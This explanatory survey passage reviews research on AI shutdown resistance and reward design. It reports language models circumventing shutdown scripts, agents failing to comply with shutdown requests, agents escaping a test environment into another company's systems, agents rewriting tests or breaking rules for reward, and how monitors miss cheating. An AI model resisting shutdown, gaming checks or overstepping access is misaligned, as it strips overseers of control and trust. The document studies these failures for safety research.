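The agent refuses to shut down whenever it expects to earn more than 0 points by continuing. If ordinary rewards are at most 1 point per step and the discount factor is 0.9, honest work is worth at most 10 points, while rewriting the reward to 2.1 points per step is worth 21 points. Nayebi completes the proof with an environment where the agent must pass through a catastrophe to reach an especially large reward.

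The result is narrower than it sounds because fixing the reward for shutdown at 0 rules out any stop reward from the start. Nayebi's own design also adds its five heads into one number, and it guarantees obedience in a one-round game where the assistant cannot rewrite its reward.

The guarantee is harder to extend to many rounds. With a discount factor of 0.5, all later rounds together can count for as much as the present one, and at 0.99 they can count for 99 times as much. The assistant might gain by disobeying once to improve its later rewards. A larger weight on obedience doesn't solve this, because later rounds also include points for obedience. Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards instead. Hudson's agent avoids the problem by ignoring later rewards.

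*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes ranking obedience strictly above task reward instead of weighting the two. Once a person has asked the robot to shut down, no amount of task reward can justify carrying on, so the designer no longer needs to know the highest possible task reward. But even a tiny improvement in obedience then outweighs any amount of useful work. The designer must therefore define obedience in a way the robot can fully satisfy.

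Obedience also helps only if someone checks the assistant's plans carefully. In one of Nayebi's examples, a plan is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, but the person in charge approves everything. The assistant waits for approval and tells the truth, but it still does harm because the person approves the plan.

### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

Some agents don't need a bonus for accepting interruptions, because the way they learn never counts an interruption against them. Q-learning already works this way, and Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that a similar method called Sarsa does so after a small change. After every step, both methods move the Q-value of the latest action towards a target:

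Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. Sarsa differs only in using the action the agent takes next instead of the best one available.

Suppose a delivery robot passes a doorway where, half the time, an operator takes over and sends it back. Going on is worth 10 points and turning back is worth 2. If we ignore discounting, Q-learning values the doorway at 10 because it uses the value of the best action. Sarsa averages the two outcomes and values the doorway at 6. If another route is worth 8 and avoids the operator, a robot trained with Sarsa learns to take it. The modified version of Sarsa uses the action the robot would have chosen, so the operator's choice no longer lowers the doorway's estimated value.

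*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Jan Leike and colleagues tested this result on the gridworld that inspired Hudson's. An agent trained with Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, allowed shutdown. An agent trained with A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to resist, but the guarantee doesn't cover methods like A2C. Thornley and colleagues add that even an agent that has never gained by avoiding shutdown might start avoiding it in unfamiliar situations.

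### Paying less for repeating the same length

Thornley and colleagues' own method works with direct policy training. It follows Thornley's earlier suggestion of giving up complete preferences. The agent should prefer some runs to others of the same length, but have no preference between runs of different lengths. They define having no preference between two runs as choosing between them at random. This differs from ranking them equally, because an agent that ranked a short run and a long run equally would choose the long one if it had an extra coin, whereas this agent should keep choosing at random.

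To train such an agent, they use a reward called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent repeats the same task many times without remembering its earlier attempts. For collecting a coin of value c, it receives

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, i is the number of the current attempt, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by m makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one, even if the long run contains more coins.

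Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9 and the agent always collects everything it can. It earns 1 point on the first attempt whichever length it chooses. If it chose the long run first, it earns 0.95 on the second attempt by choosing it again and 1.05 by switching. Over 64 attempts, an agent that always chooses the long run earns about 19 points, while one that chooses at random earns about 67 on average. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can only vary them by choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy under DReST chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible in each.

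Researchers tested DReST in a gridworld where a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses a button. An agent trained with an ordinary reward nearly always pressed the button and collected a coin worth 3 points. An agent trained with DReST pressed the button about half the time, collecting the 3-point coin when it did and a 2-point coin when it did not.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with neural networks in 200 gridworlds that the agents had not seen in training. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written multiple-choice versions. In the table, usefulness is the share of available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. Neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses between two lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

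| Test | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One familiar gridworld | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| New gridworlds, PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| New gridworlds, A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

PPO and A2C are standard training methods. The agents with the ordinary reward did better than the DReST agents on the gridworlds they had trained on, but worse on new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the DReST agents' random choices kept them from memorising their training gridworlds.

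Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses at random whether to delay its shutdown in the gridworld is safer than it sounds, because it would not choose at random whether to resist shutdown elsewhere. Resisting usually means giving something up, and it only changes the odds of a long or a short run. They compare an agent that made this trade to a person who decides by tossing a coin and then pays to have the coin biased.

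Suppose the tea robot gets 10 points if it finishes the tea and 0 if someone stops it first, and the two outcomes are equally likely. By giving up 1 point, it can cut the chance of being stopped to 5%. An ordinary agent expects 5 points if it leaves the button alone and 8.5 if it interferes. The agent that Thornley and colleagues hope for treats the chance of being stopped as 50% whatever it does. Interfering then lowers its expected score from 5 to 4, because it loses a point whether or not someone stops it. Thornley and colleagues call their argument for expecting trained agents to behave this way somewhat speculative.

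Cullen and colleagues' first test only partly supported the theory. Their language model could get more reward in expectation by influencing a human overseer, and it did so on 91% of prompts after training with an ordinary reward and on 47% after DReST. The theory predicts a rate close to zero after DReST, and a model that had learned to choose at random would score about 47%. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports stronger results from a test in which models could pay to influence when they were shut down. DReST cut the average probability that they would pay from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less.

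Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" by making models perform worse. The usefulness score does not capture some of this loss. In the language-model test, the DReST model took the short run, where it could collect only the smaller coin, on 564 of 1,000 prompts. If the coins are worth 2 and 4, the DReST model collects about 2.9 points on average and the ordinary model collects 4, yet both score 1.00 for usefulness. Thornley and colleagues describe the tax as small, but they measure it by how much extra training the agent needs.

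Cullen and colleagues also expect an agent in the real world to work effectively while treating its chance of shutdown as fixed, much as people work without being able to choose how long they live. They have not yet tested this. But if a flat battery counted as a shutdown, the agent would have no reason to make an effort to recharge. Hudson warns that such an agent may also plan for surviving a shutdown command even when its chance of surviving is tiny.

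### Shutdown tests on language models

Thorstad argues that whether the tax is justified depends on how strongly AI systems resist shutdown. In a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), thirteen language models worked through maths problems. Partway through, they were told that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. By Thorstad's account, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script and went on to answer more problems 88% to 95% of the time.

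When the user's message told the models to allow shutdown, the resistance rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3. Grok 4's rate fell only to 72%, but it fell to 2% when the message put shutdown above every other instruction. Benavoli and colleagues point out that, oddly, most models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

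Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025), two researchers at Google DeepMind, clarified the instructions by telling three models that the way to accept shutdown was to keep asking for the next problem, and resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which should have increased resistance if the models were trying to preserve themselves. The resistance seems to have arisen because it was unclear which of two instructions the models should follow.

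In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on more realistic work. They inserted a shutdown request into recordings of agents writing software or typing commands, then observed what the model did next. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request was genuine. In 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

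The table gives results for the command-line tasks. The last column shows how often a model stopped when Biyani and colleagues planted a false request in a file or query result it was reading and the model had no way to check the signature.

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
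| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When a shutdown request has no signature, a model may ignore it because it could be a trick, but a model that always stops is easy to sabotage. A reward for stopping at every request would make sabotage even easier. Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure, since in 61% of the failures in the developer sessions, the model had already confirmed that the request was genuine.

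Some models wrote that they wanted to finish. After a warning that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". We might expect this if training had rewarded models for completing tasks, since an agent rewarded at the end loses the most by stopping just before it. On the programming tasks, failures did become more common later in the work, rising from 1.6% to 6.1% for DeepSeek, but on the command-line tasks they peaked near the middle and then fell.

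Neither Biyani and colleagues nor Schlatter and colleagues changed how any model was trained, so their tests can't separate the effect of a reward for finishing from the effect of an instruction to finish. Cullen and colleagues trained the same model with two different rewards, which gives more direct evidence about reward, though on much simpler tasks.

Biyani and colleagues also tested only what models do after a shutdown request arrives. A model that talked its operator out of sending one would count as fully compliant, even though it had prevented the request, as the tea robot did by keeping its owner away from the button.

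## Language-model agents penalised for cheating and rewarded for admitting failure

The shutdown tests left open how training rewards shape the behaviour of language-model agents. Several studies from the second half of 2026 examine this question in software agents, which write code or operate other programs. The studies cover cheating on impossible tasks and breaking rules to get more done, both of which a task reward can encourage.

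### Why an impossible task rewards cheating

To train a software agent, a developer gives a language model a task, such as repairing a program, and lets it edit files and run commands. An automatic grader scores the result, often by running tests on the code. In a common method called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the actions in attempts with rewards above the group's average more likely.

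Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem that has no solution. In seven, it works honestly, fails and earns 0. In the eighth, it rewrites the tests so that its code passes, and earns 1. The average reward is 0.125, so the cheating attempt is 0.875 above average and the honest ones are 0.125 below. Training then makes the model more likely to cheat and less likely to fail honestly.

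Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, describes agents facing such tasks in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents broke out of the test environment and into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they looked for the answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. This happened during testing rather than training, so it isn't direct evidence about reward.

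### Three changes to the reward

Hochberg treats a change to the reward as a form of selection, in which behaviour that earns more than average becomes more common. In the model, an agent can work honestly, cheat, or report that the task is impossible. The task is impossible with probability w. Solving a task earns 1 point minus e for effort, while honest work on an impossible task earns nothing and has no deduction. Cheating carries a deduction of k, and a monitor, usually another AI model, detects it with probability d.

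The developer can withhold the reward when the monitor detects cheating, remove the reward for all cheating, or combine the penalty with a reward r for reporting that a task is impossible. With the third option, the developer checks a share σ of the reports and gives no reward for false ones. Honest work receives an average reward of (1 − w)(1 − e) under all three options. The table gives the average rewards for the other two actions.

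| Action | No change | Penalty if detected | No reward for cheating | Penalty and report reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat | 1 − k | 1 − d − k | −k | 1 − d − k |
| Report | 0 | 0 | 0 | r[1 − σ(1 − w)] |

Hochberg's example sets e at 0.05 and k at 0.01. With the reward unchanged, cheating earns 0.99 and solving a task honestly earns 0.95, so cheating is better even on tasks the agent could solve. If a penalty applies and the monitor catches 90% of cheating, cheating earns 0.09. That is far less than honest work earns on a solvable task, but more than the 0 it earns on an impossible one. The monitor would have to catch more than 99% of cheating to make honest work better on impossible tasks. A penalty tied to detection can also favour cheating that goes undetected. According to Hochberg, OpenAI gives this risk as its reason for leaving the reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors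 flag a training sample.

A fine on top of the lost reward deters cheating only if it is large enough to make up for the monitor's errors. In Hochberg's example, the fine has to be about 8.7 times the reward for a solved task if the monitor catches 10% of cheating, and 17.4 times if it also wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts. The developer can't choose the right fine by counting the monitor's flags, because the count leaves out the cheating the monitor misses.

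Removing the reward for cheating avoids this problem. Cheating then earns a reward of −0.01 whether or not anyone notices, and honest work never gets less than 0. The developer might make the test files read-only, score the code on tests the agent never sees and remove tasks that have no solution, much as an employer in the multitask model can forbid a competing activity. But developers can fix only the flaws they find. An agent that has learned to cheat is also slow to stop on impossible tasks, because cheating scores only 0.01 points less than giving up.

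### What a reward for honest reports does

Rewarding an agent for reporting failure gives it a better option than cheating when a task is impossible. If the reward for a correct report, r, is 1, the report earns as much as a solved problem. But the agent can also report failure on tasks it could have solved.

Suppose the effort of honest work reduces the agent's reward by 0.3 and the developer checks 20% of reports. Solving a task then gives a net reward of 0.7, while falsely reporting it as impossible gives 0.8 on average, so the agent does best by reporting every task as impossible. The developer has to check more than 30% of reports before solving a task the agent is sure it can do gives the higher reward.

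If the developer checks half of the reports, the agent still gives up on some tasks that it would probably have solved. When it thinks a task has a one-sixth chance of being impossible, honest work gives an average reward of 5/6 × 0.7 = 0.58, and so does reporting the task as impossible (1 − 0.5 × 5/6 = 0.58). Above one-sixth, reporting gives a higher average reward. Even if the developer checks every report, reporting is better for the agent on any task it thinks is more than about 41% likely to be impossible.

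These calculations leave out cheating, so they hold only while cheating earns less reward than the other two options. If the monitor catches 34% of cheating, cheating is worth 0.65. The table shows which action then earns the most reward, by Hochberg's formulas, for each estimated chance that a task is impossible.

| Share of reports checked | Honest work | Cheating | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
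| 20% | Never | Never | Always |
| 35% | Below 5% | Never | Above 5% |
| 50% | Below 7% | 7% to 30% | Above 30% |
| 100% | Below 7% | 7% to 65% | Above 65% |

When more reports are checked, the agent becomes less likely to report doubtful tasks, but it cheats on them instead. Lowering the report reward, r, has a similar drawback. With r at 0.6 and half the reports checked, the agent would choose honest work over reporting until it thought a task was 40% likely to be impossible, but it would choose cheating over reporting if cheating had a reward of 0.65. As with the tea robot's stop reward, the right value depends on the rewards for the agent's other options, and here the developer doesn't know how much cheating the monitor misses.

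The order of the changes can matter too. In simulations, Hochberg trained small neural networks with the penalty and the report reward introduced together. When one network handled every task, cheating on impossible tasks was still established after 8,000 updates in 50 of 100 runs. With separate networks for solvable and impossible tasks, this happened in 4 of 100. Hochberg suggests that the shared network learned to report less often on solvable tasks, where a false report earns less reward than honest work, and that this carried over to the impossible tasks. When the report reward was in place before the penalty, 98 of 100 runs ended with the network reporting impossible tasks.

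Nobody has tested these payoff conditions in training a real language model, but OpenAI has announced a reward of this kind in response to the July incident. Its expanded graders will also credit a model for pointing out a faulty task, asking the user to clarify it or stopping without doing harm.

Hochberg also reanalysed 295 published training runs from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, in which researchers rewarded coding models for passing visible tests and, in most runs, penalised them when a detector found signs of deception in their internal activity. A model that passes the visible tests much more often than a fuller set may have written code to suit the tests. The difference between the two pass rates exceeded 30 percentage points in 72% of runs with no penalty, and in 53%, 34% and 14% of runs with penalty weights of 1, 3 and 10. Larger penalties therefore went with better behaviour in these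 runs. The runs don't test Hochberg's predictions directly, because the penalty applied from the start of training and nobody measured what the models gained or lost by cheating.

### A penalty that improved the work

A penalty for cheating ought to work best when the agent can finish every task within the rules and the monitor catches every violation. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks of this kind in which the agent could get more reward by breaking the rules. In one set, the agent completed computing jobs on its own machine and could send a limited number of requests to an outside service. It got more work done by going over the limit, and the task reward counted only the work.

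Shen trained two versions of a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B. One received only the task reward. The other received the same reward, minus 1 point if it broke a rule at any time during the attempt. The instructions stated the rules in both cases, and a program checked the full record of each attempt.

As with the tea robot, the penalty has to exceed the most the agent can gain by breaking a rule. Shen's penalty is the same for one violation as for ten, so an agent that has already broken a rule loses nothing more by breaking another.

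The table compares the two versions with the original model on the computing jobs. Each figure is based on 48 attempts. A work score of 1 means the agent did all the available work.

| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the task within the rules | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Broke a rule | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work done under the limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
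| Work done with a higher limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The agent trained on the task reward alone did the most work, partly by ignoring the limit. The penalised agent broke fewer rules than the original model and did slightly more work under the limit. When Shen raised the limit, the penalised agent used the extra requests within the rules in 94% of attempts, so it hadn't simply learned to avoid the outside service.

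Some of this carried over to unfamiliar work. Shen took agents trained on resource limits and tested them on 32 new tasks in which the rules for approving a finished product changed partway through. Both agents did all the work, but the one trained on task reward alone finished within the rules in 53.1% of attempts, compared with 89.1% for the penalised one.

The penalty was less effective when Shen added it to the training of a model that had already learned to break rules. Violations fell but didn't disappear. Developers may also need the penalty more often than they expect. In another test, only a quarter of the training tasks gave the agent a reason to break the rules, but after 128 updates on task reward alone, it broke them for a higher reward in 97.9% of attempts at the computing jobs where that was possible.

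### When harm is too rare to affect the average

Shen's penalty applied to every attempt that broke a rule. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, studied a harder case, in which a careless action usually does no harm. If a user asks an agent to free up disk space, deleting files immediately is normally fine but occasionally destroys something the user needs. The agent could check first, but each check slightly lowers its reward.

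Suppose an agent gets 1 point for acting at once, but −0.5 in the 10% of cases where this does harm. If it checks first, it always gets 0.8. Acting at once averages 0.85 points, so training on the average reward favours it.

With a larger penalty for harm, such as a score of −4, acting at once averages 0.5 and checking is better. But GRPO usually divides each attempt's difference from the group's average by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. A larger penalty also widens the spread, which largely cancels its effect. The table shows this calculation for groups of eight attempts in which the agent checks once.

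| Attempt | One harmful attempt, scored −0.5 | One harmful attempt, scored −4 | No harmful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted at once, no harm | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Checked first | 0.03 | 0.27 | −2.65 |
| Acted at once, harm | −2.62 | −2.64 | – |

Multiplying the penalty by eight hardly changes the harmful attempt's standardised score. The attempt with a check scores higher than before, but still lower than the attempts that skipped the check and did no harm. In a group where no attempt does harm, the penalty has no effect, and the attempt with a check has the lowest reward. Losing 0.2 points then gives it as low a standardised score as the harmful attempt gets in the other groups.

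Dong and colleagues change how training combines the rewards. A person who dislikes risk might prefer a certain 0.8 to a gamble that averages 0.85. The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the sure reward that such a person would value equally. Dong and colleagues calculate it as

(1/β) log E[e^(βr)]

where r is the reward, E is the average over possible outcomes and β is a negative number that sets how strongly the person dislikes risk. With β = −2, acting at once has a certainty equivalent of about 0.47 in the example, well below the 0.8 for checking.

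Their method, tail-aware post-training (TAP), standardises the rewards in each group and then gives the lowest ones exponentially more weight. In the table's first group, the harmful attempt gets a training signal of about −6.9, while the attempt with a check gets 0.96 and the harmless direct attempts get 0.98, so the check is hardly at a disadvantage. But in a group with one check and no harm, the same formula would penalise the check about as heavily as it penalises the harmful attempt here, so the method seems to work only if harm appears in most groups. Dong and colleagues made the hazard appear in 40% of training attempts and reweighted the results to match its lower rate in use.

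They tested three small models on SafeTask, a set of 1,295 office-style tasks in which a hidden hazard is present about 12% of the time. The table shows how often each model caused harm when the hazard was present.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO, penalties 8 times larger | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 94.3% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 94.8% | 81.6% |
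| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 95.9% | 56.9% |

Training on the average reward made every model more dangerous. A Lagrange multiplier, the adjustable penalty used for walking robots, hardly helped, with harm rates of 97% to 99%. TAP did better than both, and models trained with it still completed 94% to 99% of tasks when there was no hazard. But these models caused harm in more than half of the hazardous cases, and OLMo improved by only about 3 percentage points over its untrained version. On a second set of tasks, TAP cut Qwen's harm rate from 31.2% to zero because the model learned to ask permission in almost every episode.

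Dong and colleagues penalised agents only for causing harm, so most attempts that carelessly skipped a check were not penalised. If a developer knows which checks a task needs, it may be simpler to reward the agent for making them or penalise it for skipping them, as Li and Shi recommend for agents that type commands. That requires a list of checks and gives the agent a reason to make pointless ones.

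### Whether trained agents pursue reward

The payoffs show which behaviour training favours, but an agent can learn that behaviour for different reasons. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argued that reward strengthens whatever led to it and doesn't automatically become the agent's aim. The agent's reasons matter once training ends, because an agent with a habit of admitting failure may keep doing so when nobody is grading it, while one that wants a good grade has a reason to admit failure only when it expects the grader to reward that.

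Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for the second kind of agent in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. They define *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model that has learned to act well out of habit doesn't count as reward-seeking, however much reward it earns.

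In ordinary training, an honest model and a reward-seeking one can behave identically, because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

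The researchers tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

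Later versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences more often across 14 coding tests, in which the documents concerned matters of style such as the choice of quotation marks. The results changed little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and company leaders, so the models hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general. Training a model to cheat on tests had a larger effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

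The finding is consistent with Turner's argument, which was only that reward need not become an agent's goal. Turner's rubbish-collecting robot had never received more reward by thinking about its reward button. But a language model can reason about its grader during training, and if this raises its score, training will strengthen that reasoning like any other useful habit.

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues saw the trend on only some of their own tasks. They also think a model may seek reward in one setting and not another, for example on agent tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation.

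Varied training may be one cause of reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on every task, while a habit suited to one task earns it only there. *Physics of RL* explores this in a toy mathematical model, where reward-seeking can come to dominate even from a very low starting probability if the training is diverse enough. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that such an agent might pursue something other than reward for the whole episode, such as the credit that training gives to each action.

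Other researchers want to predict which behaviours training will spread without first settling what the model wants. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a formula much like Hochberg's for real language-model training. In each round, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to

π × Ā

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour and Ā is its average advantage in reward over the rest of the group. A behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts gains a tenth as much weight as one that appears in 10% with the same advantage. Predictions that combined a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage were more accurate than predictions from frequency alone. If a model almost never admits that a task is impossible, a reward for admitting it will therefore work slowly at first, however generous it is.

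Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the same question. It introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to help developers find and change the pressures that spread unwanted traits, instead of penalising the traits that result.

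What an agent learns from one reward can also affect its behaviour elsewhere. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and observed them in over 250 new environments. They found that how the agents' behaviour carried over depended on conspicuous features of the training environments. An agent rewarded for reporting impossible tasks might likewise learn to report them only when it sees an obvious sign, such as a particular error message.

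Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and the models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training. The improvements persisted when testers tried to undermine them. However, a reward-seeking model could also do well on such benchmarks if it recognised what the graders wanted. A stronger test would change the models' beliefs about the grader and check whether the good behaviour remained.
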